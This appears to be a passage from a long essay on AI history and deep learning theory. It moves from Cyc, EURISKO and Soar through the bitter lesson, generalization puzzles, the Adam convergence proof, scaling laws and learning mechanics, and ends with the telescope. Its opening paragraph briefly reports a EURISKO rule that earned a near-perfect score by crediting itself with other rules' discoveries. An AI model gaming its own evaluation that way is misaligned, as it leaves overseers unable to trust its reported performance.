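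His next program, EURISKO, could also invent and change rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a space-battle tournament, and the fleet won. Most players brought about twenty large ships, but EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. Lenat had spent his mornings deleting the bad rules EURISKO had produced overnight, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. One rule had earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. Eventually EURISKO stopped finding new things too.

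Lenat concluded that such programs soon use up the knowledge their makers put in. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) identified a similar problem in expert systems, which did well in their specialities but failed just outside them. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. The three argued that people do better because they fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is out of ideas may think of a disease as an invading army and try to contain it. If Cyc had a rule about infiltrating an army but no medical counterpart, it could suggest that someone write one.

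Lenat and his colleagues also expected adding knowledge to Cyc to get easier. A person adding an item would copy a similar one and edit it, and the more Cyc contained, the closer the nearest match would be. They expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading, and later by doing experiments. Lenat compared this to priming a pump.

### Writing down what everyone knows

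The team began with encyclopedia articles, and even short sentences were hard to interpret. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be short compared with a metre rule, short for a water bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe. The article meant that grebes have smaller wings relative to their body size than other water birds do. If a grebe's wing were a third as long as its body, and a typical water bird's wing were half as long as its body, the team would store the ratio of those two fractions, which is two-thirds.

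The team later decided that encyclopedias were the wrong thing to copy. Readers can follow an article only because they already know many things that nobody bothers to write down, so the team set out to enter those things instead. Lenat (1995), in a later article also called *CYC*, gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and each half of a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but neither half of a table is a table. Leaving out such a fact could lead to odd results. Cyc once contained the fact that bronze is still bronze when it melts, and inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue.

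Cyc's logic let one entry cover many facts. If Cyc had 10,000 groups of living things arranged in a family tree, stating separately that no mouse is a moose, and so on for every pair, would take nearly 50 million entries. A single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other could replace them all. Some entries held by default, so Cyc could assume that birds can fly but make an exception for a penguin. Others held only in a particular context, such as a date or a religion, so Cyc could store beliefs that contradict each other.

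Cyc's language was so expressive that reasoning in it was slow. No program could be guaranteed to find every valid conclusion, and the general theorem prover often took too long to find any. Programmers therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of question, which posted their results where the others could use them. There were 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster with the general prover switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off for good. Logic was supposed to provide one general method of reasoning, but Cyc's reasoning also came to depend on many parts built by hand.

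### What Cyc achieved

By 1995, according to *CYC*, 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, puts the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat kept predicting that Cyc would soon direct its own learning.

| Date | Lenat's forecast | What happened |
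|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc will be ready to learn by reading by 1995 | People were still entering knowledge by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc will learn by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006, about half its translations from English into logic were correct |
| 2001 | Cyc will hold 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person | It held about 30 million in the early 2020s |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" and said that most of the knowledge left to add was specialist. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that one customer was the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc was to answer typed requests for patients suited to clinical studies and give a chain of reasoning for each choice. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs as customers.

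Liu argues that these projects did what ordinary expert systems and databases do, and found no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage. Lenat, however, reported that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If correct, this means that Cyc's knowledge carried over to new work, but outsiders could not check this because Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives.

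Lenat's main prediction was that knowledge would become much cheaper to add. Liu estimates that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This drop might be the effect Lenat predicted, but by then much of the new material came from business customers, and a company's written rules are easier to enter than unwritten common sense. Either way, a sevenfold drop over decades was far from enough to let Cyc teach itself.

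The obstacle was reading, because a program can't translate "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen" into logic unless it knows which kind of pen can hold a sheep. Lenat had always said that no system could learn such things from text without starting from a large hand-made store of knowledge. Yet in his last paper, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, he proposed joining Cyc to large language models, and the two men judged that the models, which had started with no such store, often understood language better than Cyc did.

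Although Cyc used formal logic, it was an attempt to build intelligence without a formal theory of it. Lenat did not think such a theory existed, and he accused people who looked for "Maxwell's equations of thought" of physics envy. He thought a system's power came from the sheer amount it knew.

### Soar

Newell began Soar in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and they concentrated on the fixed machinery that puts knowledge to use. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) calls such a system "a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence". Soar's key hypothesis is that the mind has enough regularity above the level of nerve cells for a program made mostly of symbols to capture how it works. This theory is hardly formal, because nobody can derive from it how well Soar will do at a new task.

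Soar treats every task as a search for a sequence of actions, called operators, that leads to a desired state. Programmers write if-then rules that propose operators, rate them or carry out the chosen one. All the rules that fit the situation fire in parallel, and a fixed procedure then compares the ratings. Sometimes no rule proposes an operator, the ratings don't settle the choice, or Soar has no rule for carrying out the operator it has chosen. Laird calls each of these an impasse. Soar then treats resolving the impasse as a new task and works on it in the same way.

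In the eight puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. If three tiles could slide into the gap and Soar has no rule for choosing among them, it reaches an impasse. It then simulates each move and, if only one puts a tile in its final position, makes that move. A mechanism called chunking traces which facts the result depended on and stores them as a new rule to prefer sliding a tile into the gap if it belongs there. The rule leaves out the other tiles, so it also works on boards Soar has never encountered, and the same impasse does not recur. But a rule can leave out too much, and at first Soar could not recover from that mistake.

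Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) report in *SOAR* that they had tried the system on about a dozen puzzles, several routine tasks and parts of some expert systems. The largest of these expert systems was R1, which worked out how to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. The Soar version covered about a quarter of R1's functions, and this convinced them that they could build the rest if it were worth the effort. They acknowledged that Soar still lacked some abilities, including deliberate planning, taking on new tasks by itself, and learning from instruction or reading.

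Soar's most impressive public performance came ten years later, in a 48-hour simulated military exercise in 1997. *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes a Soar program that flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. The simulated pilots coordinated with one another and with people, and could accept new orders in flight. That is a broad skill for a hand-built system, but its makers had to write rules about flying combat missions, which would be no use for configuring a computer. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) criticizes Soar because its agents do not come with general knowledge.

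Chunking did not remove this limit. It saves Soar from repeating reasoning, but Soar must reach an answer once before it can store it, and that takes relevant knowledge. Two recent projects get this knowledge from language models. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to write Soar's rules. *CogRec* (2025), a system for recommending products, queries a language model when Soar reaches an impasse, then turns the answer into a permanent rule. Cyc had the knowledge Lenat gave it but no way to gather more, and people have turned to trained systems for that too.

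### The evidence for the bitter lesson

Cyc and Soar fit Sutton's claim that built-in human knowledge helps at first and then stops helping, but he based it on other cases. One of them, chess, is weaker evidence than it looks. Sutton concedes that learning did not play a big part in Deep Blue's victory, and the machine scored positions on about 8,000 features that people had designed. The victory shows that massive search could beat players and programs that relied more on understanding, but not that the hand-designed features were useless.

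Go is much better evidence. For decades, programmers wrote Go knowledge into their programs to avoid search, but the programs came nowhere near the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with networks trained partly on human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat that version 100 games to none. Because the network's design had also changed, DeepMind trained the new network on human games for comparison. The self-taught player was beating the human-taught one within a day of training. Testing Sutton's claim requires this kind of comparison, in which the design stays fixed and the source of the knowledge changes.

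The change took longer in speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, some entrants programmed in their knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the observed result of a hidden sequence of sounds. The computer estimates from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and to produce a given signal, then looks for the most likely sequence. People still chose the list of sounds but did not set the probabilities. Such methods gradually came to dominate the field, and deep learning later reduced the hand-written part further.

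Computer vision fits the lesson less well. Modern networks have dropped most of the older hand-made methods, but Sutton notes that they kept convolution, which means sliding the same small filter over every part of a picture. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, while a separate filter for each of the roughly 50,000 positions in a picture 224 pixels square would need about 450,000. The saving depends on the built-in assumption that Brooks pointed to in his reply to Sutton, and for about thirty years that assumption helped far more than it hindered. In 2020 Google researchers tested a network with much less of it built in. Their network did worse than convolutional ones when they trained both on about a million pictures, and better when they used 300 million. Sutton could fairly count that as late support for his lesson, although convolution was still the right choice for an engineer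 with only a million pictures.

These successes also had a clear measure of performance to train or search on, such as who won the game or which words the speaker said. Nobody had such a measure for common sense in 1984, though accuracy at predicting the next word of a text later provided one.

### How far training has come

A system that plays Go is no more general than Shakey was. The Remote Labor Index tests breadth better because it uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total at 240 projects worth $144,000.

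| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025, when the index appeared | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a later leader | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

By July 2026 the best agent was matching a professional on about 39 of the 240 projects, compared with six nine months earlier.

Training produced only part of the gain. The Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and people design much of that software. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that a machine could do a whole job. An agent that falls short of a professional on most of the projects is not AGI, but it is still far broader than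 anything people have built by hand, and scores have risen fast.

### Why the hand-built systems stalled

Shakey, Brooks's robots, Cyc and Soar were built by hand, and all stopped far short of general intelligence. Their failure does not by itself show that the lack of a formal theory was the cause. The people who train language models also have no theory from which they could derive a model's general abilities, yet training has kept producing systems with broader abilities.

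Weak computers are part of the explanation. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about a millionfold between 1984 and 2024. Cyc's developers could use the faster computers, but Cyc still did not learn to read. Nobody in 1984 could have trained a modern language model, even with complete instructions. Faster computers helped people whose methods could turn computing power into new abilities, which writing assertions by hand could not do.

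The hand-built systems AM, EURISKO and Soar all learned, but mostly by working over material their programmers had supplied. A language model trains on trillions of words that other people wrote for other reasons. Lenat was right that learning needs a great deal of knowledge to work on, but wrong to think that someone had to translate that knowledge into logic first.

Poor sensors held back the robots. Shakey needed specially painted blocks, and Brooks still thinks robot hands will stay clumsy without a good sense of touch. But a lack of sensors cannot be why Cyc fell short, since language models learned about peanut butter and tables from text alone.

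It is harder to tell whether the builders had the wrong concepts. *A Dialogue on AGI* approaches this question through the human genome, which must contain, in some form, a procedure for growing a general intelligence. Its two imaginary speakers disagree about whether people could work out that procedure and write it down. One puts the chance at 95%, arguing that a single programmer wrote the first Python interpreter and that only a small part of the genome concerns intelligence. The other puts it at 1%, because evolution was under no pressure to make the procedure easy to understand.

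Both numbers are guesses, and Cyc's history gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Lenat's staff tried to write out what an adult knows, which may be vastly longer than the procedure a child uses to learn it. Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom looked for something like that procedure, but Soar tested only their own idea of it. Someone with better concepts might still write a general intelligence by hand.

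## Whether theory changes what gets built

Training has produced broader abilities than hand-building did, but that does not show how much theory contributed to the training methods. In Communications of the ACM, Dietterich says machine learning is in a theoretical crisis because experiments are so far ahead of theory. The record contains clear cases where theory changed what was built and others where it did not. The cases from before 2025 used networks that are tiny by today's standards, but engineers still use most of the methods.

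### Networks that memorise noise

In classical learning theory, a system that does well on its training examples should also do well on new ones if it is simple. A simple system cannot fit just any set of answers, so if it fits the correct ones, it has probably found a real pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether neural networks are simple in this sense.

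They used CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. They trained networks on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again from scratch with the same settings. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, gave these results.

| Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
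| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised all 50,000 random labels, and training took longer only by a small factor. It did no better than guessing on new pictures, because the labels had no relation to the pictures. Networks could also memorise labels for pictures made of random dots. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and over a million pictures, a larger network memorised 95% of the random labels.

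Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how complex a system is, is essentially how well the system can match random labels on average. For these networks it is about as high as it can be, so the theory's upper limit on the error rate on new pictures is 100%, which is uninformative.

Precautions against memorising did not explain the success either. The network got 89% of new pictures right with two common precautions, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, and 86% without them. An engineer who followed the classical account would have avoided a network with 33 weights for every training picture, but engineers used such networks because they worked.

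The question of why deep networks worked came to drive deep learning theory, according to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?* A blog post about the experiment, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, acknowledges that its title is an exaggeration. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) goes further and argues that frameworks several decades old can explain much of what happened. On this view, which patterns a network tends to learn matters more than how many it could represent.

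A simple bound shows how that can work. Suppose someone chooses a code for writing down networks before seeing the data, and the trained network takes *b* bits to write in that code. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on *n* training examples by at most the square root of (0.69*b* + 3)/(2*n*). If the network takes 5,000 bits and trained on 50,000 pictures, the difference is at most 19 percentage points. Random labels in ten categories take about 3.3 bits each, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them needs about 166,000 bits. The bound then rises above 100% and guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. The bound depends on the length of the network's description, not on its number of weights. AIXI's preference for short programs rests on the same idea.

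*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions informative bounds of a related kind for networks that read handwritten digits, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites some for models with billions of weights. These bounds apply once training has found a network with a short description, but they do not explain why training finds one. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* covers a second setback in 2019, when Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that some proposed bounds got worse as a network was trained on more examples, even though it made fewer errors. In August 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* was still addressing the question of why a perfect fit to the training data does no harm.

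### A wrong explanation and a wrong proof

Batch normalisation standardises the numbers inside a network as it trains. If a neuron produces 2, 4 and 6 for three pictures, the method subtracts their average and divides by their spread, which gives about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and used it to match the accuracy of their best image classifier in 7% of the training steps. They thought every change to the early layers altered the numbers reaching the later layers, which then had to keep readjusting. They named this "internal covariate shift" and designed the method to reduce it.

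Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by removing the supposed benefit. They trained a plain network, one with batch normalisation, and one with random noise added after the normalisation. The noise's average and spread changed at every step, so the later layers received even less steady inputs than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one. When they added the same noise to the plain network, it did not train at all.

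They also measured the shift directly, by comparing the slope for one layer's weights before and after an update to the layers below it. The shift was often larger in normalised networks. Their explanation is that normalisation smooths the loss, so a slope measured at one point is still a good guide a step further on, and engineers can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof. It also fits that other kinds of normalisation worked about as well, even though they left the numbers less steady.

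Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why batch normalization works seems to have been wrong, but it led them to invent the method. So an idea about why something should work can change what people build even if it is false. But this idea was informal, and nobody could have used it to predict the size of the improvement.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who invented the training rule Adam, published it with a formal proof that in a standard setting its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found that the proof relied on a false assumption, that Adam's effective step size never grows, and they gave a very simple example in which Adam fails.

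In their example, a single weight can move between −1 and 1. The slopes follow a repeating cycle, for example 3, −1, −1. They add up to 1, so the best value for the weight is −1. Plain gradient descent gets there because the one large step left outweighs the two small steps right. Adam shrinks each step according to a running average of squared slopes. If that average keeps only a tenth of its old value each time, the large slope raises it immediately, and Adam shrinks the large step left the most. The relative sizes of the three steps settle at about 1.05 left, 0.76 right and 0.97 right, so the weight drifts right and ends at 1, the worst possible value.

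Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average so far. Tran and Le (2019) then found that AMSGrad's proof also contained a mistake, and gave a new proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*.

Engineers mostly kept using Adam. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) point out that the makers of BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all chose settings for which Reddi and colleagues had proved that Adam can fail. They extend the result to every fixed choice of Adam's two averaging rates, and to newer related optimizers such as AdamW and Muon.

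The engineers may have been right. With GPT-3's settings, Heilman and Mohanty's three-step pattern misleads Adam only if the large slope lies between 2 and about 2.003. In that range the steps in the two directions nearly cancel, and the wrong endpoint is almost as good as the right one. Other researchers have proved that Adam converges when someone picks the settings to suit the problem. The theorem that Adam can fail concerns the worst problem anyone could construct for given settings, and engineers only have to solve the problems they have. Still, the repeating slopes and the noisy networks come close to the "simple experiments and simple theorems" that Rahimi wanted, and both corrected beliefs that good benchmark results had not.

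### Theory that came first

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote an equation for making a series of decisions. The value of a position is the value of its best move, and the value of a move is any immediate reward plus the average value of the positions it may lead to. Suppose one backgammon move gives a 60% chance of winning. Another leads with equal probability to a 90% chance or a 40% chance, so it is worth 65%. The second move is better, so the position is worth 65%. Solving the equation exactly means working out a value for every position, and backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions.

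Temporal-difference learning gets around this by learning from the positions that come up in play. Sutton's method moves each estimate towards the next one, and if the estimates already satisfy Bellman's equation, these adjustments cancel out on average. Sutton published the method in 1988 with a limited proof that it works. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it to train a small neural network to play backgammon against itself. After 1.5 million training games, one version of his program, TD-Gammon, lost a 40-game series to a leading player by a single point. Experts changed some of their opening moves because of the program.

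Tesauro took the learning rule from a published theory, which is better evidence that theory changed what was built than the mere existence of an earlier theory would be. Bellman's influence is less direct. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had used a similar technique in the 1950s, and Sutton drew on psychologists' accounts of how animals learn. Chris Watkins worked out the full connection with Bellman's equation in 1989. No proof covered a neural network like Tesauro's, so he had to find out by experiment that the rule worked. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed that the method can go wrong with such networks.

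Boosting is a clearer case, because it began as a purely theoretical question. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that always does slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it could, and his proof gave a procedure for doing it.

The method trains a first classifier as usual. It trains a second on examples chosen so that the first gets exactly half of them right, which forces the second to learn something new. It trains a third on examples where the first two disagree, and the three then vote. If each is wrong on a fraction *e* of its own examples, the vote is wrong on at most 3*e*² − 2*e*³. When *e* is 40%, this bound is 35%. Treating each trio as a single classifier and repeating the process lowers the bound to 28%, 20%, 10% and then 3%.

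This takes 243 classifiers, which is hardly practical. In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire followed it with AdaBoost, which trains one classifier after another and gives more weight each time to the examples the previous ones got wrong. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost in 2001 to build a fast face detector, and detectors of this kind soon appeared in digital cameras. Later versions of boosting are still a standard choice for data in tables. Researchers would have had little apparent reason to try Schapire's construction without first asking whether it was possible.

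### What people concluded from *Perceptrons*

Theory can also discourage people from building something. A simple perceptron, an early kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out the limits of such machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. For example, a simple perceptron cannot be set up to output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

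The machine has weights *u* and *v* and answers yes when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0. When only one is on, the answer must be yes, so *u* and *v* are each greater than *t*. Then *u* + *v* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine also answers yes when both are on.

A second layer removes the problem. One neuron can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert also proved harder results about perceptrons with limited detectors in front of them, but their theorems did not cover networks that learn in several layers. They expected extending their work to such networks to be "sterile", but presented this as an intuition for others to test.

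Many researchers nevertheless came away from *Perceptrons* believing that neural networks were a dead end. Interest stayed low until the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well networks with several layers could learn. Historians disagree about how much the book was to blame, because funding was already moving towards symbolic programs. Its theorems are still correct, but researchers read too much into them, as some robot builders later did with Chapman's results on planning.

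### Forecasting and tuning from small models

Scaling laws have influenced the design of language models more than any theorem has. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss falls as a network's size, data and computing power increase. Their fit implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text, and developers followed this by building very large networks.

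In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks and got a different answer. One of their fits was

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text. The 1.69 is the part that no amount of size or data removes. The formula favours a smaller network and more text than DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher, so the team trained a new one, Chinchilla, with roughly the same computing power.

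| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests with a quarter of the weights. A curve fitted to experimental results had changed what DeepMind built, although nobody could derive it from theory. Such curves can also mislead. An earlier one from Kaplan's team underestimated the value of extra training text because the team had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run.

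Mathematics contributed more to hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. Trying many step sizes on a large network costs too much, but engineers cannot simply reuse the best one from a small network, because the best step size usually changes as a network gets wider.

The best step size changes with width because each neuron adds up signals from every neuron in the layer before. The weights start out random, so the signals partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the width. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up in proportion to the width. In a layer 16 times as wide, an update of the same size per weight has 16 times the effect. Adam's updates are about the same size however steep the slope, so an engineer using Adam should divide the step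 size for that layer by 16. The initial weights and the output layer need different rules.

Greg Yang and colleagues derived these rules by working out what happens as a network's width becomes infinite. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), they tuned a network with 40 million weights and carried the settings over to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, which was 16 times as wide. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model beat the original GPT-3 model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large.

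Real networks are not infinitely wide, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully account for how well the rules work. For the rules to work, the best settings must quickly stop changing as networks get wider, and researchers have only begun to explain why this happens.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is coming, and they gave five lines of evidence. Transfer is one of the best examples in their argument.

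Researchers can solve exactly for how some simplified networks learn. In a two-layer network without the usual nonlinear steps, let *a* be how much of a pattern the network has learned and *s* the pattern's full strength. Under suitable starting conditions, *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*). If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and *a* starts at 0.001 for both, the network has half learned the strong one after about 1.0 units of time and the weak one after about 3.5. Real networks also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones, though nobody has a general solution for how they learn.

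Very large networks can be easier to analyse than small ones, just as physicists can derive the gas law by treating a gas as infinitely many particles. An infinitely wide network behaves in one of two ways, depending on how engineers scale its initial weights. In the "lazy" case, each weight hardly changes and mathematicians can calculate nearly everything, but the network never learns new features of its data. Yang's rules keep a network in the "rich" case, where it does learn them. Simon and colleagues suspect that real networks are just rough approximations to infinite ones. They say that a general benefit from being finite would prove them wrong if nobody could get it in any other way.

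Their third line of evidence is that overall measurements often follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the main example. Another comes from networks that sort pictures. By the end of training, such a network gathers each category into a tight cluster, and the centres of the clusters form a regular shape, which is an equilateral triangle when there are three categories.

Researchers have also begun to separate the effects of different hyperparameters. With ordinary gradient descent, doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step, while taking half as many steps, produces almost the same training run. Simon and colleagues compare such rules to the Reynolds number, which lets engineers predict turbulence in a pipe without calculating the water's path.

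Finally, different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Language and vision models also represent things more similarly as they improve, although a 2026 result suggests that the degree of similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. If design details matter so little, a fairly simple explanation may cover many networks.

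Much of this evidence consists of regularities that experimenters noticed and theorists have since partly explained. It is good evidence that there is something to explain, but weaker evidence that theory will change practice. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little role in practice. They expect answers within a decade to ten open problems, including how to predict the exponents of scaling laws before training anything and why Adam outperforms plain gradient descent on language models.

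Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have failed, to which they reply that successful deep learning is recent and that experiments on it are cheap and quick. Another is that language models are too complicated. They agree that a full account is far off, but think "local theories" of single parts, such as the transfer rules, can help in the meantime. They accept that people also need a theory of the data. As for a model's overall behaviour, they see their mechanics as the physics of deep learning, which would underlie a biology of the mechanisms inside networks and a psychology of what models do.

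*Quick paper review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, finds the case that some theory is possible stronger than the case that it would be useful. It objects that learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics and has explained things people already knew. It makes an exception for the transfer rules, but notes that people could also have found them by experiment or from a toy model. It adds that engineers who work on language models had told the reviewer they did not find academic theories of this kind useful.

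One could say the same of many useful theories, since enough trials will often find the rule without the theory. Yang and colleagues still avoided most of those trials, which supports the weak claim that theory makes building more efficient. It is harder to answer the reviewer's other complaint, that even a complete learning mechanics would not reveal what algorithm a particular network has learned.

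*thoughts on learning mechanics*, written by someone who works in the area, is much more hopeful. It notes that people wrote the basic equations of deep learning, whereas in physics they had to discover them. Its author considers a scaling exponent a good test of a theory because that one number depends on the data, the design and the training method, but has yet to see a satisfying theory of data. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* is more doubtful. It compares deep learning to teaching a student a skill, and its author strongly suspects that no full theory exists. If the comparison holds, theorists may have to settle for useful rules about particular stages of training.

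### Whether AI will supply the theory

The last objection Simon and colleagues consider is that AI will understand itself before people do, so people need not develop a theory. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from scientists working with AI rather than from AI alone, and that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can read. *Quick paper review* considers this their weakest reply.

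The part about scientists and AI looked less secure by the end of the year. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discusses a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who posted the algorithm, wrote that AI had produced the main ideas with minimal human involvement, and that they had checked, simplified and clarified those ideas.

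*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) describes two more results by AI, both about linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear limits. One is an efficient method whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the figures have. The other disproves a conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The simplex method, which businesses have used since the 1940s, moves along such edges, so on some problems it can be slow whatever route it takes. It is usually fast on the problems businesses have, and the disproof may change practice as little as the theorem about Adam did.

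Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems but argue that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

If a computer has checked a proof that a system will behave in a certain way, an engineer can rely on it without understanding the argument, provided the theorem is clearly stated and its conditions fit the system. A proof checker would have rejected the original proof about Adam. But even a correct proof would not have settled whether to use Adam, because the theorem did not cover the networks people wanted to train.

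In deep learning, much of the work is finding the right statement to prove. The open problems that Simon and colleagues list include how to define a "feature" and how to measure whether two networks represent things in the same way. Neither a person nor a machine can prove a theorem about features without choosing a definition, and a poor definition could lead to many correct but useless theorems.

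AI may well propose better definitions too. Engineers could test these by their predictions, for example by using them to predict the exponent of a scaling law and then training networks to check it. They could use a theory that passed such tests without understanding it, much as they use scaling laws now. But they would need to understand it when a prediction failed and they had to work out which assumption was wrong.

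## What older technologies show about the order of theory and invention

Deep learning has a short history, so people who argue about what theory will do for it often turn to older technologies. LeCun named five inventions that he said came before their theories. Simon and colleagues use two of them, the steam engine and the aeroplane, as precedents for a theory of deep learning. The dates are mostly right, but in several cases the inventors already relied on a different theory from the one LeCun named.

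### The telescope

People had worn spectacles for about three hundred years before anyone could explain how they worked. In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler showed that the eye's lens forms an upside-down image on the retina, and that spectacles bring this image into focus. Four years later Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle maker, applied for a patent on a telescope. At least two other people claimed similar inventions within weeks, and nobody got a patent.

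Historians disagree about how much optics Galileo used when he improved the telescope in 1609. He wrote that he reached the design by elimination. Flat glass changes nothing and one lens is not enough, so he tried a convex lens with a concave one. Intellectual Mathematics' *The telescope* concludes that theoretical optics played no part. Zik and Hon worked with replicas that magnify 14 and 21 times, and argue that Galileo knew a good deal about illumination, resolution and field of view. Both could be right, since a craftsman can learn such things by working with lenses, without deriving them from a theory. In *Instrumental practices in seventeenth-century optics*, Cocquyt (2026) examined some of the oldest surviving telescope lenses and doubts that there was a single moment of invention.

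The theory came quickly. Kepler wrote most of it in August and September 1610, according to Søren Larsen's introduction to his 2025 translation of Kepler's *Dioptrice*. Kepler did not know the exact law of refraction, so he used a rule from his own experiments: a ray's angle from the perpendicular is about two-thirds as large inside glass as outside. For a ray that arrives at 30 degrees, the rule gives 20 degrees, and the exact law gives 19.5 for typical glass. The rule is almost 5 degrees off at 60 degrees, but rays in a telescope arrive at small angles, where it is accurate.

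Kepler also used this rough theory to design a telescope with two convex lenses. Nobody built it at the time, according to Museo Galileo's *Conceiving New Telescopes*. It had a much wider field of view than Galileo's design, and astronomers eventually switched to it. LeCun is right that the telescope came before its theory, but only by about three years, and the theory then led to a better one.

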